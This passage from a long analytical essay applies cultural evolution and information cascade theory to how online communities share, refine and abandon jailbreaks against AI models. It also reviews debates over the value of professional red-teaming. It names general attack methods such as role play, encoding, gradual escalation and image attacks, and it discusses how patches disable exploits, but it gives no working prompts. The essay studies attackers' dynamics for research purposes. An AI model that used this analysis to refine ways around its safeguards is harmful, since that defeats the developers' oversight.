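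The lack of cancelled releases is weak evidence that professional red teaming is just for show, because a company that fixes what its testers find has less reason to cancel, and some of the models were already public. The lack of accounts of repairs is a more serious problem, because without them an outsider cannot tell whether a company fixed a problem or ignored it.

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that hardly anyone would accept, such as leaks of private information. The weaknesses that researchers reported to developers usually persisted. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT output its training data. OpenAI made the attack harder only after the researchers published it, 90 days after they had warned the company.

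Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for every exercise. Before testing, the organisers should say which version they will test, against what threat, and what would count as success. During testing, they should record the testers' time, tools and instructions. Afterwards, they should say who will fix each weakness and how the fix will be checked. A public report should at least give the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer changed, and what other tests the model went through.

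### The practitioners' reply

Practitioners accept much of this criticism. Ahmad and colleagues cite it and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. They add that it is expensive, can distress the people who do it, and describes a system only at one moment. They defend it as a way to explore new capabilities before anyone knows enough to design a reliable standard test. Feffer and colleagues' own review supports this defence, finding that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

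Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that testing should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth to the attacker, rather than to prove a system safe. Microsoft therefore put its Phi-3 models through several rounds in which one group attacked the models and another fixed them. Its red team only identifies problems, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. On this view, a round of testing has succeeded if the next team needs longer to find a problem.

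OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts partly answer the complaint about repairs, since they connect particular weaknesses to particular changes. For example, after government testers built a sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one exploit. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, though the British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Both companies chose to cooperate, and a less willing developer could still keep testers out.

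Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers to account. FAR.AI has proposed one such threshold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which also presents the July 2026 comparison described earlier. This minimum standard consists entirely of defences that developers already use, so a company that falls short of it cannot easily argue that the defences are impractical.

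The developers do not treat expert teams as a replacement for the crowd. Anthropic says that public bug bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialists find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot. This is the company's impression from running both, and it gives no count of what either group missed.

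## What cultural evolution theory predicts about shared exploits

Cultural evolution is the change in a population's shared practices as people copy them, modify them and keep some versions over others. On a forum, it might begin when someone posts a jailbreak that works half the time. A few readers change it, one new version works more often, and the next readers copy that one. If this continues, the community may end up with exploits that none of its members could have devised alone. Anthropologists call this build-up cumulative cultural evolution and usually study it in tools such as bows and fishing nets.

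Cultural evolution can easily fail to improve shared exploits. If everyone uses the same exploit, users have no alternatives to choose from. If they can't tell which version works better, bad changes spread as easily as good ones. And an improvement doesn't help later users if it disappears before anyone builds on it.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned these ideas into a simple mathematical model to explain why the Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool and seem to have given up some that their ancestors made. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years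 ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

Henrich's explanation was that isolation left too few people to learn from. The model describes a population of $N$ learners, each with some level of skill. In every round, all of them try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, because it is hard to learn something like straightening an arrow shaft by watching. A few end up better, through luck or experiment. Two numbers describe how the copying goes:

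- $\alpha$, the copying loss, is how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill.
- $\beta$, the spread of outcomes, is how much the learners' results differ from one another.

Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average of this curve is $0.577\beta$ above its most common value. The best of $N$ people is typically $\beta\ln N$ above the average, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

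The change in average skill over one round follows from these two facts. Everyone copies the best person, who is $\beta\ln N$ above the old average, and the learners fall short of that person by $\alpha-0.577\beta$ on average. So average skill changes by

$$\beta\ln N-(\alpha-0.577\beta)=-\alpha+\beta(0.577+\ln N).$$

A larger population helps because its best member is likely to be further ahead of the rest. A wider spread of results also helps, even though more of them are bad, because the next learners copy only the best one.

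Skill improves only if the population is larger than

$$N^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}.$$

This critical population is about 83 when $\alpha/\beta$ is 5 and about 616 when it is 7. A population of 200 would therefore get better at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. Henrich thought something similar had happened in Tasmania, where stone tools improved a little while bone tools disappeared. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimated that about 800 of them were learning any one skill, after allowing for children, older people and the division of work between the sexes.

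Adding learners has diminishing returns in this model. Doubling their number adds $0.69\beta$ to the change in each round, whether it rises from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

### The dispute over whom people copy

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In their simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only a parent or whatever was most common. When learners copied someone at random, size mattered only within a certain range. They thought field studies suggested that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

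Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that the Tasmanians had lost any complex skills. To make a bone point, people broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough, which is easier than making the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to produce. Finally, the researchers looked for studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity, such as environmental risk. Six of the eight they found showed no effect of population size.

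Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model had already relaxed the rule. Suppose learners copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise. Average skill then changes by

$$p\,[-\alpha+\beta(0.577+\ln N)].$$

Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. Population has no effect only if $p$ is zero, meaning that nobody ever copies a better performer. Henrich and colleagues cited studies in which people learned first from their parents and later from more skilled people. They also argued that $N$ should count everyone who shares information. A study that counts only one group leaves out neighbours who share information with it, so it may find no effect even if the theory is right.

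The assumed shape of the skill curve matters less than whom people copy. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, an earlier paper by Vaesen, replaced the Gumbel curve with an ordinary bell curve and got much the same result, with a somewhat lower risk of losing skills. Henrich and colleagues also pointed to a study in which the skill of women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique followed a Gumbel curve.

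The reply is convincing about the mathematics, but it doesn't establish that population size explains the archaeological record. *Expanding the causal menu*, a later paper on human evolution, quotes a review by Collard and colleagues that found more than two-thirds of tests did not support the hypothesis. Henrich's side can answer that these tests counted the wrong population, but almost any negative result can be explained away like this unless somebody measures contact between groups.

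Contact is easier to measure on a forum, where replies, links and reposts show who has seen what. The result about copying whatever is most common is more relevant to forum users than results that assume people learn from their parents. If users choose exploits by popularity, as in an information cascade, a larger community may have no advantage.

### Perfect copies that stop working

Learners in Henrich's model watch an expert and try to reconstruct what the expert knows, but a forum user can copy and paste the text of an exploit. When copying is perfect, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero. Everyone soon has the best available exploit, and then progress stops because all the copies are the same. Further improvement has to come from users who deliberately change the text.

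Yet exploits do stop working, because developers retrain models, add safety classifiers and patch particular weaknesses. The text survives on the forum, but an update can disable every copy on the same day. In Tasmania, by contrast, people lost the knowledge of how to make a tool that would still have worked.

Henrich's model needs two changes to fit this case. Suppose $N$ users each alter the best current exploit once. Let $\alpha$ now be how far a typical altered version falls below the original, and $\beta$ how much the altered versions differ. First, a user whose version is worse can return to the original, so the exploit loses no effectiveness from a round in which every alteration fails. Second, the model must subtract $\delta$, the effectiveness that the exploit loses to the developer's updates in each round. The community makes progress if tinkering gains more than $\delta$ per round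 on average.

The table compares Henrich's model with this version, using $\alpha=5$, $\beta=1$ and arbitrary units of skill or effectiveness.

| People learning or tinkering | Change per round in Henrich's model | Exploits, no updates | Exploits, updates cost 1 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 83 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 200 | +0.9 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

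With these numbers, an altered version has about a 0.7% chance of beating the original. Without updates, even a group as small as twenty makes progress, though slowly, because its best version never gets worse. So there is no critical population when copying is perfect and the model isn't updated. Updates create one, about 200 people in this example, and a developer can raise it by patching faster.

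Only people who alter exploits count towards $N$, so a forum with 50,000 readers may have a very small $N$. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees counted about a dozen active people on Twitter. In the table's example, a group of that size would gain less than 0.1 per round, and almost any regular patching would cancel that out.

In Henrich's model, complex skills disappear first because they are hard to copy. Complex exploits need not be hard to copy, since a long text is as easy to paste as a short one. But copying loss still matters for exploits that depend on judgement. In gradual escalation, for example, the user leads the model towards a forbidden request over several messages and has to react to its replies. A posted transcript shows what worked once, but a reader may not know what to do when the model answers differently.

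Popularity may also make an exploit stop working sooner, because developers read the same forums and are more likely to notice a jailbreak that thousands of people share than one that ten friends keep to themselves. A larger community would then improve its exploits faster but also lose them faster. Henrich's model doesn't include this effect, so its prediction about population size is less certain for exploits than for bone tools.

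Users also have to recognise the best exploit before they can copy it. Henrich assumed that everyone can, but a screenshot of an exploit that worked by luck looks like a screenshot of one that works reliably. The more often users copy lucky results, the less they gain from having many versions to choose from.

### Experiments on group size

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to test the effect of group size. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the task, a 15-round computer game in which players could make an arrowhead or a fishing net. The net was harder to make but brought a larger reward. Players began with demonstrations of both and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead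 and permanently lose the ability to make the net.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The disagreement is partly about what to compare. According to Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, Andersson and Read estimated how many large groups would have ended up with only the simple tool if their members had behaved like people in small groups, and thought that the actual number was higher.

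Sixteen people have eight times as many chances as two people to preserve a difficult skill. A large group can therefore do better overall even if each member does worse. Likewise, a big community will find more exploits just by making more attempts. To show that its members benefit from one another's work, a researcher would have to compare the community with an equal number of people working alone.

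Other experiments varied how many people each participant could learn from. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) had people solve jigsaw puzzles after seeing partly finished puzzles from the previous generation of participants. The number of pieces placed rose over the generations when each participant saw three earlier attempts, but not when they saw only one.

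*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite for paper planes. When participants saw the work of one earlier person, their planes flew further over the generations, improving about as much as those of people who learned alone. Planes did not improve when participants saw the work of two or four people. The paper suggests that the extra designs may have overwhelmed participants' memory.

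The difference may lie in the tasks. If one person has solved the left side of a jigsaw and another the right, a third person can combine the two. But a wing copied from one paper plane may spoil the balance of another. Exploits probably include both sorts. Forum users can keep the texts in front of them, so memory should be less of a problem, but someone who opens a channel with hundreds of jailbreaks still has to decide which to read.

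### Groups that are too well connected

Large communities may also settle too early on one approach. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with 144 students in 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Some mixtures produced a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible.

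The game had two lines of discovery, A and B. A player could reach the third new ingredient on either line alone, but needed the third ingredient from both lines to go further.

In twelve groups, each student saw the results of all five other members after every attempt. The other twelve groups each worked as three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts students saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own.

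| Ingredients found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third on line A | 50% | 92% |
| Third on line B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, another player usually adopted it within two attempts, so the whole group tended to follow one line. These groups produced their best remedies after 35 attempts on average, about halfway through the game, and then stopped improving. Switching to the other line would have meant accepting worse results for a while.

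Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven then combined them. In three of the five groups that failed, separation did not produce variety because all the pairs happened to choose the same line.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress eventually required a combination, and they made copying easy. They point out that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory also lose skills, so some intermediate amount of contact is probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reached the same conclusion in *Divide and conquer*. Forum users can store exploits as text, so they lose less through isolation than toolmakers do, and the best amount of contact may be lower for them.

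Earlier studies disagreed about whether well-connected groups are better at solving complex problems. In theoretical work from 2007, Lazer and Friedman found that these groups did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because they stopped exploring too soon. In a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts, people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. The better-connected groups did better, even though the map had several peaks where a group could get stuck.

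Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict to the kind of problem players faced. On Mason and Watts's map, players could move from any position to any other, so a group stuck on a poor solution could escape it with one lucky move. In the remedy game, players had to make the earlier discoveries on a line before they could reach its best mixtures.

Some searches for exploits resemble the map. If role play stops working, anyone can switch to encoded text without weeks of preparation. Others resemble the remedy game, because an attacker has to get past several safeguards and may need a separate method for each. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent was one of these. Separate communities should have the greatest advantage in such attacks, provided they sometimes share their findings.

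The order in which people meet can affect how variants spread, even if everybody eventually meets. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*, simulated populations of 8, 16 or 32 people who met in pairs until each had met all the others. When the order of meetings kept parts of the population separate for longer, the population took longer to settle on one variant, and good variants spread in bursts with slower change in between. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which populations develop separately and produce further innovations when migrants bring their ideas together. If jailbreak communities behave similarly, exploits should improve suddenly after one community discovers another's archive.

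### Tweaks, leaps and simpler versions

Online programming contests resemble a jailbreak forum more than most laboratory tasks do. In a 2018 study, Miu and colleagues examined contests in which entrants could copy one another's code. Small tweaks to existing entries were much more common than large leaps to something quite different, and they produced most of the steady progress. The results of leaps varied far more. Most users who want a working jailbreak have the same reason to prefer tweaks, since a small change to something that works is less likely to fail completely.

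But the programmers could see a score for every entry. Forum users often have only the poster's word or a screenshot as evidence that an exploit works, so they may add tweaks that do nothing. After ten rounds of copying, an exploit might contain several phrases that nobody has tested separately.

Practices can also become simpler as they spread. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) asked pairs of strangers to choose spaces in a virtual car park at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. They paid a high price if they picked the same space and got a discount if they picked different spaces of the same colour. The colours and prices changed each round, so the partners needed a general procedure.

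In a preliminary study, 58 pairs invented procedures for this task. Yu and Thompson selected three complex ones and taught one to each of 1,348 new participants. Each participant then played with a partner who had learned either the same procedure or a different one. Only some pairs could chat halfway through. The table shows the share of pairs that kept to a procedure they had learned.

| | Could chat | Could not chat |
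|---|---|---|
| Partners had learned the same procedure | 59% | 24% |
| Partners had learned different procedures | 52% | 11% |

Whether partners had learned the same procedure made little difference when they could talk. When they couldn't, few pairs with different procedures kept either one, and 38% of the successful pairs among them used a simplified version, compared with about 10% of successful pairs in two of the other conditions. The simplified procedures were less fair, because one partner always got the cheaper space instead of the two taking turns.

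People who use a jailbreak don't have to coordinate with a partner, so they have less reason to drop its complicated parts. They could still drop some when they combine exploits from different places. Someone who finds a screenshot with no explanation may leave out a step because, unlike a reader in a discussion thread, they can't ask why it is there.

A shorter exploit may be an improvement if the missing parts were useless. A researcher would have to test both versions on the same model to find out. Yu and Thompson's participants also did not pass anything on to another generation, so the experiment covers only the beginning of the process.

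### Predictions for the community record

If users improve exploits by copying and changing them, the theory and experiments suggest several patterns that researchers could look for in forum archives.

1. Later exploits should have traceable ancestors. People who paste text usually preserve some of its wording, so researchers should be able to arrange many exploits into family trees. But users who recirculate exploits with trivial changes would leave family trees too. Later versions should also work more often, unblock more tasks or survive more updates than their ancestors did when tested on the same models.

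2. Most successful new exploits should be tweaks of existing ones. A few should be leaps that introduce a new kind of method, and their success should vary more. After a successful leap, researchers should find many tweaks of the new method.

3. Larger communities should improve their exploits faster, with diminishing returns. A researcher should count the people who alter exploits, ignoring those who only read or repost them. An increase from 50 to 100 such people should help about as much as an increase from 500 to 1,000. The pattern may be hard to see if developers patch the most popular exploits first.

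4. Partly separate groups should have a greater variety of exploits than a single community of the same total size. A forum where everyone reads the same posts should improve quickly and then stall. When separate groups make contact, some of their members should combine methods that no group had put together before.

5. Exploits should fail in batches when developers update their models. Versions that depend on the same weakness should stop working together, however many people have copied them. A community with several unrelated families of exploits should recover sooner than one that has spent months refining a single family.

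## What information cascade theory predicts about shared exploits

Economists use the term "information cascade" for a series of people who follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, while network scientists use it for the tree that forms as people pass something on. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018), a study of Facebook, uses the term in the second sense, for posts that people share with friends, who share them again.

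Either kind of cascade can occur without the other. If a thousand people repost a funny screenshot of a jailbreak and none of them tries it, they create a large tree of shares without ignoring any evidence. If a thousand visitors to a website each pick the exploit ranked most popular, despite having reasons to doubt it, they may be in an economist's cascade even though nobody has shared anything. The economists' theory is about whether a crowd picks good exploits, and the network research is about how exploits reach people.

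### How two choices can settle the matter

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) proposes an explanation for why people often behave alike and then all change at once. Its basic model applies to an exploit as follows.

Somebody posts an exploit that is equally likely to work or fail. Users decide one after another whether to adopt or ignore it. Each has some private evidence, such as experience with similar exploits, which points to the right choice with probability $p > 1/2$. Users also see what everyone before them chose, but not the others' evidence or whether the exploit worked.

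The first user follows their own evidence, so the second user can infer it from their choice. If the second user's evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second user chooses at random.

If the first two users both adopt the exploit, the third knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did too. Together, these outweigh one piece of unfavourable evidence, so the third user adopts the exploit even if their own evidence is unfavourable. The fourth user therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after that. If the first two users both refuse, everyone after them ignores the exploit. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third relies only on their own evidence.

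The chance of a wrong cascade follows from these rules. Suppose the exploit is good. The first two users both adopt it with probability

$$p\left(p+\frac{1-p}{2}\right)=\frac{p(1+p)}{2},$$

and both wrongly ignore it with probability

$$(1-p)\left(1-p+\frac{p}{2}\right)=\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2}.$$

Otherwise they disagree, with probability $p(1-p)$, and the next two users are in the same position as the first two. Since some pair eventually agrees, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is the chance that a pair agrees on the wrong choice, divided by the chance that it agrees at all:

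$$\frac{(2-p)(1-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

By symmetry, the chance is the same if the exploit is a dud. The last column of the table shows the results if users break ties by following their own evidence instead of tossing a coin.

| Chance that one user's evidence is right | Chance of error when deciding alone | Chance of a wrong cascade | Chance of a wrong cascade if nobody tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
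| 60% | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

If each person's own evidence is right 60% of the time, a forum of ten thousand people is barely more likely to choose correctly than one person deciding alone. Together, its members have more than enough evidence to get the answer right, but almost none of it affects their choices. Even when each person's evidence is very weak, the chance that a cascade begins within the first ten people is above 99.9%.

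The order in which people arrive can decide the outcome. If two users with favourable evidence come first and two with unfavourable evidence come next, everyone adopts the exploit, but if the same four arrive in the opposite order, everyone ignores it.

A forum where everyone uses the same exploit is not necessarily in a cascade, because its users may have found the best one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a herd as everyone behaving alike from some point on. Users who could see one another's evidence would also end up in a herd, but they would almost certainly be right.

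### Experiments with urns and songs

Anderson and Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. They secretly picked one of two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two-thirds of the balls in the other were of a second kind. Each participant looked at one ball from the chosen urn, announced which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but never saw the earlier balls.

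In most rounds where the early guesses favoured one urn, later participants followed them even when their own ball suggested the other. With evidence that is right two-thirds of the time, the formula above gives a 29% chance of a wrong cascade. The experiment shows that reasoning can lead people into a cascade when they cannot check the answer. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues also cites a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own evidence.

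A forum differs from an urn experiment because users choose among many exploits and can try them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied a situation more like a forum in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

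The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. One group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other eight groups, which the researchers called "worlds", had about 700 people each. They also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the eight worlds were repeated runs of the same experiment.

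The first of two such experiments showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second put them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group, so it was harder to predict which songs would be popular. The experiments measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

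Both effects were stronger when the website ranked the songs by downloads. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers ran the two experiments one after the other and recruited participants from different parts of the same youth website. About 36% of participants in the first experiment were female, compared with 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much.

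They describe their result as similar to an information cascade but not identical. People differ in their taste in music, so a song, unlike an urn, has no correct answer. Participants could also listen to a song before downloading it, but the average participant listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs, and half listened to one at most. A crowd can therefore concentrate on a few options even when its members could easily test the others, because people use popularity to decide what to test.

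### What changes when users can try the exploit

In the basic model, nobody learns whether the exploit works until it is too late to affect anyone's choice. In practice, a user can paste an exploit into a chatbot and see the reply within seconds. This should break most wrong cascades, because a cascade contains little information. When each user's evidence is right 60% of the time, two matching choices raise the chance of being right only to 63%, and thousands more don't raise it further. A user whose test is right more than 63% of the time should trust the test over the forum when they disagree.

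How quickly testing corrects a mistake depends on how often a good exploit works. Suppose that a dud never works, and that a user who is initially 63% confident that an exploit is good tries it repeatedly and fails every time.

| How often a good exploit would work | Failures before the user should think it is probably a dud |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 |
| 1 try in 10 | 6 |
| 1 try in 100 | 54 |

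Forum users will soon abandon an ineffective exploit that supposedly works half the time. They may believe for much longer in one that supposedly works once in a hundred tries, particularly if they can blame each failure on something mundane, such as bad luck or a recent update.

Users learn faster if they also see one another's results. The 2021 review compares groups whose members see only earlier choices with groups whose members also see all the earlier evidence. Groups of the second kind become almost certain of the right answer as they grow. A forum where everyone honestly reported both successes and failures would come close to the second kind. Since users seldom post their failures, readers have to guess how many people tried an exploit and gave up.

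Testing exposes exploits that don't work, but it does much less to correct the mistaken belief that an exploit is useless, because users who believe this don't try it and so never see it work. Even if a forum's reports of results were perfect, its users would learn only about exploits that somebody had tried. Wrong cascades among exploit users should therefore be mainly cases where everyone ignores an exploit that works.

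Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example of this from farming. Iowa farmers who adopted hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941 had known about it for an average of nine years before they planted it. Trying a new kind of corn takes a growing season, though, so the farmers had more reason to wait than someone who can test an exploit by pasting a paragraph.

### Where people may still follow the crowd

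Cascades are more likely when people have to give something up to get their own evidence, according to the 2021 review. If the crowd's choice is already slightly better than a guess, a test is worth running only if it improves on that choice by enough to justify the trouble. Testing an exploit usually takes the user's time, though someone who tests dangerous requests may also lose an account.

A user can try a finished role-play jailbreak in seconds, but may need weeks to learn whether a different general approach, such as attacking through pictures, would work against a new safety classifier. If several respected users have returned to role play, a newcomer might reasonably do the same and never collect the evidence that would have shown the others were wrong. Users could then converge early on one approach, as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups did, but through a different process,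 since members of those groups could see all the results.

Users also have to decide whether a model is worth attacking. Some models take much longer to jailbreak than others, so a hobbyist might break one many times in an afternoon and get nowhere with another. Users may leave a model alone if it has a reputation for being secure, and the lack of posted exploits then seems to confirm that reputation. Outsiders can't tell whether hundreds of people have failed to break the model or hardly anybody has tried.

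A user who repeats an exploit can't always tell whether it succeeded, for example if the answer is about biology and the user has no training in it. The most convincing evidence available is then the replies to the original post, where other people without training say it worked.

False popularity can become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants in an online music market, researchers made popular songs look unpopular and unpopular ones look popular. Most songs moved towards their false popularity over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Someone who buys or fakes upvotes for a worthless jailbreak might therefore attract real users, at least while few of them can judge the results.

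### Famous users and public tests

A well-known expert can start a cascade alone. If the first user's evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, and the others know it, the second user should copy the first even when their own evidence disagrees, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone afterwards should do the same, so the whole forum relies on one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders, and prove that later users would do better if the first person were slightly less reliable than the rest, because the second person would then use their own evidence.

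This could matter a lot if the interviewee who counted about a dozen active people on Twitter was right. When one of them says that a technique no longer works, hundreds of readers may drop it without trying it. The effect would be smaller if the experts disagreed in public, or if readers with relevant experience slightly overestimated their own judgment. Overconfident people reveal their own evidence by acting on it, which helps everyone who comes later.

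The 2021 review notes that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges would not just follow their elders. A contest organiser could get a similar result by hiding the entries until the end. If 25 people judge an exploit independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, compared with 63% for a cascade. Public contests that keep attacks secret may get this benefit by accident, although the secrecy also prevents people from building on one another's work.

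Occasional public evidence can also correct a wrong cascade. In one of the 1992 paper's calculations, each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, and a cascade turns out right 81% of the time. Cascades are right 86% of the time if one extra piece of evidence of the same quality becomes public per thousand people, and 98% of the time if ten do. By this calculation, a few forum members could correct most of the crowd's mistakes by retesting exploits and publishing every result, including the failures.

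The effect of public evidence depends on when it arrives. Once a cascade has begun, public evidence can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal their private information. But a weak public signal before the first choice can do harm by starting a cascade that would otherwise have begun later and with more information. A rumour on a new model's release day that the model resists role play might have this effect.

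### Trees of shares and adoption curves

The economists' model has people choose one after another, but it doesn't predict when they will choose. Marketing researchers often use Frank Bass's model to predict how many people will adopt something new each week or month. His paper *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested the model on eleven kinds of household goods and got good predictions of the timing and size of the sales peak.

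Suppose $M$ people will eventually adopt an exploit and $N$ of them already have. In the Bass model, the number who adopt it in the next period is

$$\left(a+b\,\frac{N}{M}\right)(M-N).$$

The first factor is the chance that a person who has yet to adopt the exploit does so now, and the last is the number of such people. The chance has a fixed part, $a$, for people who find the exploit without help from earlier users, and a second part that grows as more people use the exploit and depends on $b$, the strength of imitation.

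The table shows two invented exploits, each of which reaches 1,000 people in the end.

| Day | New users when imitation is strong ($a=0.02$, $b=0.5$) | New users when imitation is weak ($a=0.3$, $b=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 300 |
| 3 | 42 | 166 |
| 5 | 81 | 73 |
| 8 | 135 | 17 |
| 10 | 105 | 6 |

When imitation is strong, the number of new users each day rises to a peak and then falls, and the running total forms an S-shaped curve. When $b$ is smaller than $a$, the first day brings the most new users, as with a blockbuster film. The same should happen when a popular account announces an exploit to all its followers at once.

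*The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn) lists the model's assumptions, several of which are doubtful for exploits. The model assumes that the number of eventual adopters is fixed, but a developer can reduce it almost to zero with one update. It also assumes that earlier users can only encourage later ones, whereas forum members also warn one another when an exploit has stopped working. Forecasters tend to fit the model to successful products and so overestimate the adoption of new ones, and anyone who studied only famous jailbreaks would similarly overestimate the spread of new ones.

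Even a perfect S-shaped curve would not show that people got the exploit from one another, because advertising and news coverage can produce the same shape. To find out, a researcher needs to know who passed it to whom. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) represents each item's spread as a tree, in which a line connects each person to the person they got it from. It defines structural virality as the average number of steps between all pairs of people in the tree.

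For example, if one person posts an exploit and 100 others copy it directly, any two of the copiers are two steps apart, so the structural virality is just under 2. If the 101 people instead pass it along a chain, the average distance is 34. A real tree usually falls in between, and a high value means the exploit spread through many generations of sharing.

Goel and colleagues collected about a billion cases in which someone introduced a news story, picture, video or petition to Twitter. If a user posted something that an account they followed had already posted, the researchers attributed the post to the most recent such account. Each introduction and the posts traced back to it formed a cascade. About 99% of all posts came from the people who introduced an item or from their direct followers, and only one cascade in 4,000 grew to 100 people.

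The large trees varied widely in shape, but most were closer to broadcasts than to chains. Even pictures and videos with at least 10,000 posts had a median structural virality below 3. Petitions, which had fewer large accounts to promote them, had a median between 7 and 8. Size and structural virality were almost unrelated except for news, where the correlation was a weak 0.2. In one sample, the item that spread most like a broadcast and the one that spread most like a virus had nearly identical adoption curves.

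Structural virality therefore doesn't predict a particular curve. If exploits spread the way pictures did, each one's popularity should depend mostly on the largest account or forum that posted it. Private groups make this spread harder to trace. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks in circulation, found that some users of the chat service Discord asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. If a member posts one anyway, a researcher who sees only public posts will miss the earlier generations and mistake the leak for the start.

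To find an information cascade in the economist's sense, where people ignore their own evidence and copy others, a researcher has to compare what people chose with how well the alternatives worked. Neither the Bass model nor a tree of shares shows whether people ignored their own evidence. The Bass model's measure of imitation also includes sensible copying by people who saw a friend succeed.

### Patterns that would reveal a cascade

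If users choose exploits because others use them, a few exploits should get most of the attention, and their lead should be larger than their quality justifies. A researcher could check this by testing a sample of popular and obscure exploits many times on the same version of a model, then comparing success rates with the number of users. If the popular ones work much better, quality is enough to explain their popularity, and cascade theory isn't needed. Attention should also be more concentrated on websites that sort exploits by votes than on those that sort by date, as the second music experiment suggests.

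Among exploits that work equally well when retested, those that happen to get a few upvotes in the first hours should end up far more popular than the rest. Communities that don't read one another's posts should settle on different favourites, as the eight separate groups of listeners did in the music experiment. Popularity should differ most between communities for exploits of middling quality, since very good ones usually become popular and very bad ones seldom do.

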